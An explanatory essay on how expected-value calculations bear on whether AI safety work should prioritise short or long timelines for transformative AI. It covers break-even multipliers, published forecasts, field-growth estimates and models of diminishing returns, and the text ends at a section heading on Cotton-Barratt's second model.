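# How much should AI safety work favour short timelines? The expected-value calculations

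## The formula and the size of advantage it requires

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. People in the field disagree about when AI will become powerful enough to test that work, and many give a range of decades. Some argue that they should concentrate on the possibility of an early date, even if a later one is more likely, because a month of effort achieves more when few others have prepared. Others suspect that the field already gives early dates too much weight. Several writers have tried to turn the dispute into an expected-value calculation. They multiply the probability of each possible arrival date by the good that extra work would do if that date were the true one, then add up the products.

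A researcher has two job offers. In the first job, she would test the safety measures on AI companies' current systems. Her results will help if powerful AI comes within five years and resembles those systems. If it comes later, the companies will have replaced the systems and her results will be useless. In the second job, she would help set up a university programme that trains safety researchers. Its first graduates start work in six years, so the programme achieves nothing if powerful AI has already arrived. Real projects seldom divide this cleanly, but the simplified example shows what she needs to know to choose.

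She needs her *timelines*, meaning her probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives. *Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically. She also needs the *marginal impact* of each job, which is the good that one extra unit of work does, given everything else that other people will do. Safety research as a whole could matter enormously in the late case while one more researcher adds little to it, and only the second fact bears on her choice. *Leverage* is marginal impact conditional on a given arrival date, before she multiplies by the probability of that date. The calculation is then

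expected value of the work = Σₜ p(t) × leverage(t)

where p(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives at date t and Σₜ stands for adding up over all dates.

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to work on. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord thinks that much of the public disagreement over AI timelines arises because people focus on different parts of this product. Those who worry about catastrophe talk about the next few years because AI arriving then would matter so much and has a decent chance of happening. People with more conservative views reply that ten or twenty years is more likely, without considering importance or leverage. Both claims are true under Ord's own probability distribution.

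### Two scenarios and one ratio

The researcher's problem has only two cases. Call the short-timeline scenario S (transformative AI within five years) and the long-timeline scenario L (anything later), so that p(S) + p(L) = 1. The first job is worth p(S) × leverage in S. The second is worth p(L) × leverage in L. The first job wins when

leverage in S ÷ leverage in L > p(L) ÷ p(S).

The left side is the *leverage multiplier*, which is how many times as much good a unit of work does in the short scenario as in the long one. The right side is the *break-even multiplier*, the value of the leverage multiplier at which the two jobs have equal expected value. It equals the odds against early arrival.

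| Probability of the short scenario | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 1% | 99 |

As the probability of short timelines falls, the required advantage rises slowly at first and then very fast. It goes from 1 to 3 as the probability drops from 50% to 25%, and from 19 to 99 as it drops from 5% to 1%. Few people can tell a 1% belief from a 5% belief by introspection, so someone whose probability is in that range doesn't know whether she needs an advantage of 19 or 99. Errors matter less around 20%, where being off by five points changes the requirement from 4 to either 5.7 or 3.

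The ratio of the actual multiplier to the break-even multiplier also shows how much value is lost by choosing the wrong job. If the break-even multiplier is 4 and work does eight times as much good in S, the short-timeline job is worth twice as much as the other. If work does only twice as much good in S, the short-timeline job is worth half as much.

The clean case assumed that each job is useless in the wrong scenario. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that assumption in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks most people should focus on short timelines. In his view, this work has more leverage because it is more neglected now, less will have changed before it is needed, and early arrival would probably be riskier. He also thinks that work aimed at early arrival carries over fairly well to a later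 one, and that work aimed at late arrival tends to carry over less well to an earlier one in practice.

Transfer of this kind changes the threshold, and the change is easy to work out. Suppose the short-timeline job keeps a fraction *a* of the other job's value if L turns out true, and the long-timeline job keeps a fraction *b* of the first job's value if S does. The break-even multiplier becomes

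p(L)/p(S) × (1 − a)/(1 − b).

If the short scenario has a 20% probability, setting *a* to one half and *b* to one fifth lowers the required advantage from 4 to 2.5. Swapping the two fractions raises it to 6.4. Greenblatt expects *a* to be larger than *b* but gives no numbers, so these fractions are only illustrative. Ord gives reasons to doubt that *a* is always high. By 2035 the leading companies, the core technology and the US government may all have changed, so he would be less excited about approaches that depend on the details of today's world. How much of a project's value transfers between scenarios therefore has to be judged project by project.

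### What current forecasts require

Ord's forecast is for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (that is, if it pursued aims its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In March 2026 he put the median at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years, and gave about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years. His view held through the summer. In an interview recorded in July, which Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, summarises, the median was still 2038, although Ord would not rule out arrival within nine months. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for roughly human-level AI.)

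Greenblatt forecasts a different event, the full automation of AI research and development. In his reply to Ord he gave it perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. In his fuller account, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he writes that at the start of the year he had expected about a 15% chance by the end of 2028. He raised this to a little under 30% after new models did better than he had predicted and he saw AI systems finish programming jobs that would take a person months or years. That revision cuts the break-even multiplier roughly in half, from 5.7 to under 3. He warns that his guesses are unstable on reflection, and he had moved back towards longer timelines in the week before he published.

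Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a third milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in later terms.

Those figures are out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone about a year and a half earlier. One reader of its charts put the new median at July 2029. If that is right, the chance of arrival in the current term is below one half but well above 28%, and the break-even multiplier for a project that has to produce its benefits within the term is between 1 and 2.6.

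The same update moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the Automated Coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project, which makes these forecasts, shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update. Kokotajlo's inputs to the group's simplest model explain his date. He estimates that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speedup of 20 times. The speedup minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, puts the probability of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

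The group's newer forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The formula requires the probability that AI *will* arrive by a date, and in the July interview Ord lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" among the common mistakes. Suppose someone accepts Halstead's 60% but sees a 1 in 5 chance of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past January 2030. Her probability drops to 48%, and the break-even multiplier rises from 0.67 to 1.08. The short-timeline job now needs a leverage advantage to break even, whereas before the correction the long-timeline job did.

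| Forecast | Milestone | "Early" means arrival | Probability | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI, on his definition | within 3 years | 10% | 9 |
| | | within 5 years | about 20% | 4 |
| | | by 2038 | 50% | 1 |
| Greenblatt, under *Broad Timelines*, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | within 2.5 years | 25% | 3 |
| | | within 5 years | 50% | 1 |
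| Kokotajlo, as Ord reports him | AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | by January 2029 | 28% | 2.6 |
| | | by January 2033 | 63% | 0.6 |
| | | by January 2037 | 76% | 0.3 |
| Halstead, for the AI Futures Project | Automated Coder, if nothing slows development | by January 2030 | 60% | 0.7 |

The multipliers are calculated from the stated probabilities, and the 10% in the first row is the lower end of Ord's 80% interval. None of them is very large. For someone who gives early arrival a one in five chance, short-timeline work has to do a little over four times as much good if AI does arrive early, which is a strong claim about leverage but not an outlandish one. When the multiplier is below 1, the long-timeline job is the one that needs an advantage.

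### Why the rows cannot be compared

Greenblatt and Ord are forecasting different events, and one could follow the other by years. The table's probabilities, 50% within five years for Greenblatt and 20% for Ord, therefore don't show that Greenblatt is two and a half times as confident.

Even a single forecaster's timelines depend on the milestone. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of AI R&D parity by the end of 2028, meaning that a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gives about 26% for full automation by then, when firing them would slow progress by only about 5%. His medians for other milestones are further apart. He puts AI R&D parity at early 2031, and parity across everything needed to sustain the AI industry and win wars, including autonomous factories, at late 2034. Kokotajlo's forecasts are spread even more widely.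 His 80% interval for AI at the level of top experts runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. For superintelligence, AI far beyond any human, a commenter under *Broad Timelines* gives his interval as 2027 to 2195.

Adding a fixed delay to the median date for one milestone does not reliably give the median date for another. Greenblatt's median for AI that beats top experts falls about three and a half years after his median for AI R&D parity, yet he expects the wait between them to have a median of only about 1.75 years, provided that parity comes before 2035. Both steps have a small chance of taking a very long time, and when he adds them together, those long tails push the median of the total beyond the sum of the two medians. A proper conversion needs a joint forecast of both events, which few people publish.

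The length of the wait is disputed. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, thinks fully automated AI research could be plausible by 2028 but might not change much at first. A company that replaced its whole staff with AI might see the pace of progress only double if a shortage of computing power holds research back, or it might see progress go ten or twenty times faster. Greenblatt's milestone could pass years before Ord's if the pace only doubles, but the two would nearly coincide with the larger speedup.

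The milestone affects leverage as well as probability. Ord chose his to mark the date by which people must have had their effect, for instance by solving alignment (the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend). A commenter objected that his examples of civilisational change are vague and could happen at different times. Ord granted both points, but replied that with a more precise milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, he would need a second forecast of how that event relates to the deadline he cares about. Ord's choice is better for this calculation. A researcher who takes the Automated Coder as her cut-off will count everything she finishes after that date as useless, even though some of it may still arrive in time to help, and so she will underrate the long-timeline job.

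Her probability and her leverage must refer to the same milestone. They are easy to mismatch because Ord uses "transformative AI" both for his own threshold and for the different one behind Kokotajlo's probabilities, which are split by presidential term.

### Moving the dividing date

Even with the milestone fixed, the cutoff between "short" and "long" timelines is arbitrary. On Ord's distribution, the break-even multiplier is 9 if "short" means within three years, 4 if it means within five, and 1 if it means by 2038. An advocate of short-timeline work could therefore seem to win the argument just by choosing a later cutoff.

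The leverage multiplier also changes, because each scenario now averages over different years. The following illustration combines Ord's probabilities with made-up leverage figures. Suppose a unit of work does 8 units of good if transformative AI arrives within three years (10% likely), 4 if it arrives in years three to five (10%), 2 if it arrives between then and 2038 (30%), and 1 if it arrives later (50%). Suppose also that work aimed at a scenario is equally suited to every date within it.

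| "Early" means | Average leverage, early | Average leverage, late | Leverage multiplier | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within 3 years | 8 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 9 |
| within 5 years | 6 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| by 2038 | 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 |

With the cutoff between short and long timelines at three years, long-timeline work is ahead by almost two to one. With the cutoff at five years, short-timeline work is barely ahead, and at 2038 it is far ahead. The beliefs about timelines are the same in every row. Whether safety work should favour short timelines therefore depends on where the cutoff is, and two people with identical beliefs can disagree if they have different cutoffs in mind.

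It makes sense to divide short timelines from long ones according to when the projects being compared would produce results. The researcher's training programme produces nothing for six years, so she needs to split timelines at six years, and a forecast for 2038 is of little use to her.

She can also avoid the line by going back to the full sum. Multiplying each period's probability by its leverage gives 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 35%, 17%, 26% and 22%. This *leverage-weighted distribution* shows where the expected value of the work lies. Arrival within three years has a 10% probability but more than a third of the weight. Nearly half of the weight still falls after the five-year mark, even though leverage is eight times as high in the first period as in the last.

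### Whether early arrival would be good

Leverage compares only how much one more unit of work adds to the outcome if transformative AI arrives early and if it arrives late. Whether anyone should want it to arrive early is a separate question, which depends on how the two outcomes compare as a whole.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the best date for building superintelligent AI, given the risk of existential catastrophes such as human extinction. It starts from a 50% chance that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would cause such a catastrophe, and guesses that each further year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. A year's delay would add only about 0.0001 percentage points of risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards. On those guesses, delay is well worthwhile unless other dangerous technologies, such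 as synthetic biology, add more than a percentage point of risk a year in the meantime. The paper describes these figures as very uncertain. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the best date for people already alive, and does not analyse which date would minimise existential risk.

The two questions can have very different answers, as a made-up case shows. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 30% in the short scenario and 70% in the long one, and one more research team would raise these to 32% and 71%. Late arrival is far better for the world, but the team does twice as much good in the short scenario. If the short scenario has a probability of 20%, the team should still work on the long one, because the short scenario's multiplier of 2 is less than the required 4.

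The formula also treats the probabilities of different arrival dates, p(t), as fixed, but some projects try to change them. A treaty that delays transformative AI would change p(t) and might not affect leverage. In the made-up case, shifting one percentage point of probability from the short scenario to the long one adds 0.01 × (70 − 30) = 0.4 points to the chance of a good outcome. The research team adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points by working on the short scenario and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points by working on the long one. Delay and research can therefore be compared in the same units, but the break-even table can't be used to rank delay. One commenter under *Broad Timelines* thinks the field puts too little effort into delay relative to alignment research, and that this matters most if timelines are short.

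### How the calculation developed

The calculation grew out of a broader question about when to work on any existential risk. In a 2014 essay, Ord introduced the term *nearsightedness* for the value that work loses when it is done long before a risk arrives, while the risk's shape is still unclear. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that, other things equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. He used explicit models and gave three reasons: uncertainty about when each risk will come, diminishing returns (each further unit of work achieves less than the one before) and the expectation that more people will join in later. He was choosing among risks, but the same reasoning applies to the possible dates of a single risk. In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*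 examined how quickly donors should spend, given that AI might be less than ten years away, and concluded that they should probably spend more now. Attempts to estimate the leverage term itself followed in 2026, including Levin's weights for projects with different delays and estimates from the research group Forethought. Greenblatt's reply to Ord that year relies on the same term, and his first reason for higher leverage, that fewer people are doing the work now, is one that Cotton-Barratt had already modelled.

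## Field size and diminishing returns

If transformative AI arrives in three years, the people who have to make it safe can draw on what researchers know today plus three more years of work. If it arrives in thirteen, they can also draw on the work of the following ten years, probably done by a much larger field. One person's year of work is a bigger share of the total if AI arrives sooner, and with diminishing returns it does more good. This is the main source of the leverage multiplier.

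The total that matters is the field size R, meaning all the relevant work anyone does before the deadline. A researcher who starts today joins the same small field whether AI comes early or late. But if it comes late, thousands of later researchers will have time to discover whatever she would have discovered, so her own work may change nothing.

Most research has no deadline of this kind. An extra dollar for a malaria vaccine brings the vaccine forward slightly, and people benefit during the time gained. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) calculates the value of such a dollar from the field's yearly spending at the time of the discovery. If the field is then spending $100 million a year, the dollar brings the discovery forward by a hundred-millionth of a year. Work before a deadline helps mainly by raising the chance that the field finishes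 in time, so calculating its value requires a rule that relates total work to that chance.

### Deriving logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt derives such a rule in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a companion piece to his 2015 report. He gives each problem a difficulty D, meaning that it stays unsolved until people have put in D units of work and is then completely solved. For some projects, such as giving every child a laptop, planners can estimate D fairly well. For others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values, they don't even know its order of magnitude. As a rough test, he counts a problem as this uncertain if no range from X to 10X deserves more than a 30% probability of containing D.

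The simplest way to express the ignorance is to choose a lowest plausible difficulty a and a highest plausible difficulty b, and to treat every order of magnitude between them as equally likely. The chance that R units of work are enough is then the fraction of those orders of magnitude that R has covered:

chance of success = ln(R/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve is the good that one more unit does:

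marginal impact = 1 ÷ (R × ln(b/a)).

Suppose that making AI safe could take anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely. A field that does 1,000 researcher-years before the deadline has a 25% chance of success, and one that does 10,000 has a 50% chance. Returns are *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling adds the same amount, about 7.5 percentage points, wherever it starts. One more researcher-year raises the smaller field's chance of success by about 1 in 9,200 and the larger field's by about 1 in 92,000.

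The term ln(b/a) is the same in both fields, so it cancels when one marginal impact is divided by the other. The leverage multiplier from field size is then R(L)/R(S), which can be calculated without knowing how hard the problem is. The range of difficulty could differ between the scenarios, but the logarithm keeps the effect small. If the early problem's difficulty ranged over three orders of magnitude and the late problem's over six, the multiplier would only double. Cotton-Barratt leaves ln(b/a) out of the simple version of his 2015 model for that reason.

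Two other complications also cancel out when comparing early and late AI. First, the field has already worked on the problem without solving it. This rules out the lowest difficulties and raises the marginal impact of further work, but by the same factor in both scenarios. Second, the problem might be impossible to solve. In the discussion under *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. This probability cancels out if it is the same in both scenarios.

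The rule fails outside the range from a to b. Suppose any adequate solution takes at least 20,000 researcher-years and the field will do only 8,000 before an early deadline. One more researcher then achieves nothing in the early scenario, however neglected the work is. Cotton-Barratt describes a milder version, in which a problem has a predictable, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units and another part of unknown difficulty. No total below 1,000 can succeed, and much of the probability may lie just above it. Someone who thinks safe AI requires a long programme of routine engineering and testing should check whether an early deadline leaves time for it before using 1/R.

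The rule is still an approximation inside the range, because real beliefs about difficulty probably form a hump, with middling values more likely than extreme ones. In his example, the flat distribution is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range, but an error of that size could still decide a close comparison.

### The 2015 estimate

The first model in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report puts the 1/R rule into the two-scenario formula. In his scenario S, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years. In his scenario L, they first have to deal with it 20 to 70 years away. He leaves out later dates because present work probably matters less for them. He takes the chance that an extra unit of work solves the safety problem to be proportional to n/R, where n measures how relevant work done now will prove. If v is the expected value of that unit,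 dividing one scenario by the other gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × R(L)/R(S).

The first ratio is the reciprocal of the break-even multiplier, and the product of the other two is the leverage multiplier. The model assumes that the extra researcher does not affect other people's work. Cotton-Barratt did not think this assumption was accurate, and his second model drops it.

For numbers he turned to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where he worked, which closed in 2024. Eight of them estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. He also collected five estimates of each of the other ratios, without discussion. The median ratio of probabilities was 0.22, the median ratio of relevance was 1.5, and the median ratio of field sizes was 10:

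0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

The leverage multiplier was 15 and the break-even multiplier was 4.5, so work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable as work aimed at late AI. Most of this advantage came from field size. If the two fields had been the same size, the ratio of the multipliers would have been 0.33, and work aimed at late AI would have been three times as valuable.

These numbers are now dated, and they came from only a handful of colleagues. The calculation multiplies three medians, so its result may not match what any one colleague believed. Using some individuals' estimates instead of the medians reverses the answer. Cotton-Barratt hesitated to take the result at face value and concluded only that the field should perhaps pay more attention to early AI.

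The forecast dates have changed too. His early window ends in 2035, and the median ratio of 0.22 implies an 18% chance of early arrival, provided that AI arrives within the 70 years. Ord's median of 2038 is only three years after the window ends, and his threshold is probably more demanding than "roughly human-level". Using the model today requires new scenarios as well as new probabilities.

The estimate for field size also looks low in hindsight. The midpoints of the two windows are 35 years apart, so a tenfold increase between them means growth of less than 7% a year. The field has grown several times as fast since 2015.

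The arithmetic was clearer than the choice of what work to do in case AI came early. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the post announcing the report, asked what such work would look like. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, working on ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI could learn them easily. He added that all of these could turn out to be useless.

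### How steady growth produces the multiplier

Suppose outside causes, such as public alarm about AI, make the total amount of safety work ever done grow at a constant annual rate g. If the late deadline falls T years after the early one, the multiplier from field size is (1 + g)^T.

| Yearly growth in total work | 5-year gap | 10-year gap | 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
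| 15% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 9.3 | 87 |

The growth rate here is that of the total work done so far, which nobody measures directly. Staff and spending counts measure the work done each year. Cotton-Barratt shows that the two grow at the same rate if yearly work has been growing at a steady rate for a long time. At 25% growth, the total is five times the current year's work, and about half of it was done in the last three years.

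Someone who gives early arrival a 20% chance needs a multiplier of 4. If the field grows 25% a year, the difference in field size alone provides that multiplier once the two deadlines are a little over six years apart. At 15% growth the gap has to be about ten years, and at 10% more than fourteen.

Each scenario covers many possible dates, so the gap isn't a single number. Cotton-Barratt notes that the correct calculation averages 1/R, not R. If the late field is equally likely to be 10 or 100 times as large as the early one, its average size is 55 times as large, but the multiplier is only 18. An extra researcher matters most in the futures where the field stays small, so those futures dominate the average.

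For the same reason, the first few years of the late scenario limit how large the multiplier can get. Ord's March 2026 distribution puts about 80% on AI arriving after five years, including about 30 percentage points before 2038. If the probability in each period is placed at its midpoint and total work grows 25% a year, the multiplier for a five-year cutoff could not exceed about 10, even if extra work did no good at all when AI arrives after 2038. The 87 in the table applies to a case with only two possible arrival dates, exactly twenty years apart, and nobody holds such beliefs.

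The field may also grow faster if AI is three years away than if it is thirteen years away, because AI progress will probably be obvious and attract more money and people. If the field grows 40% a year for three years in the early case and 15% a year for thirteen years in the late case, the multiplier is 2.2. With 15% growth in both cases, it would be 4.0.

Safety research by AI systems also counts towards R. Suppose human researchers would do 10,000 researcher-years before an early deadline and 93,000 before a late one, and in either case AI systems would do the equivalent of another 50,000 shortly before the deadline. Including the AI research raises the totals to 60,000 and 143,000, and the multiplier falls from 9.3 to 2.4. The argument from field size is therefore weaker for anyone who expects AI to do most of the safety research just before it becomes dangerous, unless they expect AI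 to do much less of that research in the early case.

### How fast the field is growing

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. Its author's count for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. These figures support several growth rates.

| Basis | Yearly growth | Multiplier for a 10-year gap |
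|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, curve fitted to 2010–2025 | 21% | 6.7 |
| Technical staff, 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025 | 26% | 10 |
| Technical staff, 30 in 2015 to 600 in 2025 | 35% | 20 |
| All staff, 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 | 40% | 29 |

The first row is probably too low because the author drew the curve by giving every organisation its present headcount in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it began. A commenter who was around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people in the world were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and the author agreed that the curve's figure of about 50 was too high. The third row uses the commenter's guess, although he may have had a narrower kind of work in mind. The rows that start in 2022 may be too high because the newer count includes organisations that the older one missed.

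The headcount is rough because the author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter noticed that the new edition raised the numbers for past years and suggested that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. An undercount affects the multiplier only if the proportion of people missed changes from year to year, because a constant proportion cancels out of R(L)/R(S).

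The largest gap may be inside the AI companies. The analysis lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts the total from Olson (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, at roughly 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. Much of the difference may come from different definitions of safety work. The analysis includes only teams working full-time on safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). It also leaves out many academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

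Spending has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each major donor gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $409 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026. Some money is counted twice, because one listed fund gives to another. The growth is also overstated, because Coefficient's 2025 figure comes from a public database that omits some grants, while its 2026 figure is its whole expected budget. Neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

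Tripling the money does not necessarily triple the work. Coefficient Giving says in a hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that when it hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. A commenter was unconvinced and named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million immediately. If the funder is right, staff numbers are a better guide to R's growth rate than donations are.

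Growth may also come in jumps. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, sketches a scenario in which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn their shares into donations in 2028. Under a strict definition of AI safety, yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays flat. The field can use only $0.92 billion in 2028 and does not catch up until 2033. Chuzeville's figures imply that the field uses about $34 billion from 2029 to 2035. If it had used $3 billion in total by the end of 2028, moving the deadline from then to the end of 2035 would multiply total spending by about 12. This is a scenario, not a forecast, but it shows how much total spending can depend on whether the deadline falls before or after a single event.

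At the other extreme, the field might stop growing, though a later deadline would still give people more time to work. Suppose the field has done 5,000 researcher-years of relevant work so far and stays at 1,100 people. It will have done 8,300 by a deadline three years away and 19,300 by one thirteen years away, which gives a multiplier of 2.3. If the work done so far turns out to be irrelevant to the AI that arrives, the multiplier is 13 ÷ 3, or 4.3.

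The growth rates in the table cannot last indefinitely. At 40% a year, 1,100 people become almost 32,000 in ten years and more than 900,000 in twenty. The causes of the growth are also uncertain. An earlier version of the funder list, *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), observed that the big donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. This is some evidence against assuming that forces outside the field drive its growth.

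### If returns are not logarithmic

The appendix to Cotton-Barratt's report warns that the assumption of logarithmic returns does "quite a bit of work" and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions. To see by how much, replace 1/R with 1/R^η. When the exponent η is 1, returns are logarithmic. When it is 0, they don't diminish at all and field size gives no advantage to early work. When it is above 1, they diminish faster than logarithmically. The 2015 medians then give

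v(S)/v(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10^η.

| η | Value of early work relative to late work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.48 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 10 |

Work aimed at early AI is more valuable than work aimed at late AI if η is above about 0.48, and less valuable if η is below that.

Evidence on η comes from other fields. In a follow-up on whole areas of research, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns tend to be logarithmic when an area contains many different problems and people solve the easiest ones first. If he is right, a field whose resources grow exponentially should make progress at a constant rate. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern in 1978, finding that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rose linearly while resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed roughly the same pattern, although other explanations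 are possible.

Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. He found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields and a square-root relationship in new ones. If progress is proportional to the square root of R, marginal impact is proportional to 1/√R and η is 0.5. On the 2015 medians, this makes early and late work almost exactly equal in value. AI safety is a young field, and about four-fifths of the technical organisations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* date from 2020 or later. However, Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

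Returns could also diminish faster than logarithmically. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers a search among lines of inquiry whose promise varies by many orders of magnitude. If researchers can identify the most promising ones fairly reliably, the best few yield most of the possible gains, and total progress cannot exceed a fixed limit, however much work is done. Such a limit corresponds to an η above 1.

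The next table applies the same test to current forecasts, assuming a ten-year gap between the early and late deadlines and equally relevant work in both scenarios. It shows how large η must be before field size alone justifies aiming at early AI.

| Yearly growth in total work | 25% chance of early arrival | 20% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| 15% | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.6 |
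| 25% | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

With logarithmic returns and 25% growth, field size is just enough to justify favouring short-timelines work, even for someone who gives early arrival only a 10% chance. With 10% growth, it isn't enough for someone who gives early arrival a 25% chance. With square-root returns, it is enough only in the bottom left cell, where the two kinds of work are almost equal in value.

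For a single problem of unknown difficulty, η depends on how hard the problem is likely to be. An η of 1 corresponds to every order of magnitude of difficulty being equally likely. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, in which each order of magnitude is less likely than the one below it by a constant factor. This implies an η above 1 and strengthens the case for early work, because a large late field would probably have solved the problem without additional work.

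An η below 1 means that higher orders of magnitude of difficulty are more likely. At 0.48, the value at which the 2015 conclusion reverses, each order of magnitude is about 3.3 times as likely as the one below it. For the example problem, which takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the probability that it takes more than 100,000 is then 70%. A person who thinks AI safety is probably that hard has less reason to favour early scenarios than the logarithmic formula suggests, because the small field in an early scenario would probably fail with or without her.

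## When work now produces more work later

If a safety researcher trains two students, or a government funds a laboratory because of her paper, her work today will have made the field larger by the deadline. The argument from field size leaves out this effect. Her work has longer to multiply when the deadline is late, so the omission biases the comparison towards the short-timeline job.

### Growth, self-improvement and course setting

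In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave nearsightedness as a reason to postpone research on specific risks. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may discover that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved it anyway. But he thought three other kinds of work are more valuable when done early.

*Growth* means creating future labour, for example by raising money or persuading people to join. *Self-improvement* means gaining a lasting ability that takes little to keep up, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. *Course setting* means working out whether the whole effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it if so, which is worth more if there is still a long way to go.

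Ord thought that an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He expected recruits to bring in others, with growth of 10% a year or more until the most easily interested people had joined. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast might lose its original values or collapse.

He then guessed that specific research done straight away could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much. He had a long wait in mind, citing a survey in which the experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among the leading researchers in the group was 2050.

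The factor of ten depends heavily on that wait. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money and staff, at 10% to 25% a year. If the effect of recruiting one person compounds at 25%, it grows tenfold in about ten years and a hundredfold in 21. At 10%, growing tenfold takes 24 years. Over three years the effect at best doubles, so growth work is mostly useful if AI arrives late.

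Some research also has to start early because it has many stages, each dependent on the one before. Extra staff can't shorten such a sequence much, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

Research and growth are also hard to separate. One reader replied to Ord that a movement needs something to gather around, and that interesting research is better at attracting people who want to do research than talking about research, which attracts people who like to talk. Ord had already allowed in his essay that early research can give a field academic credibility or help it raise money. The value of a research project therefore includes the later work it brings in as well as its findings.

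### Cotton-Barratt's second model

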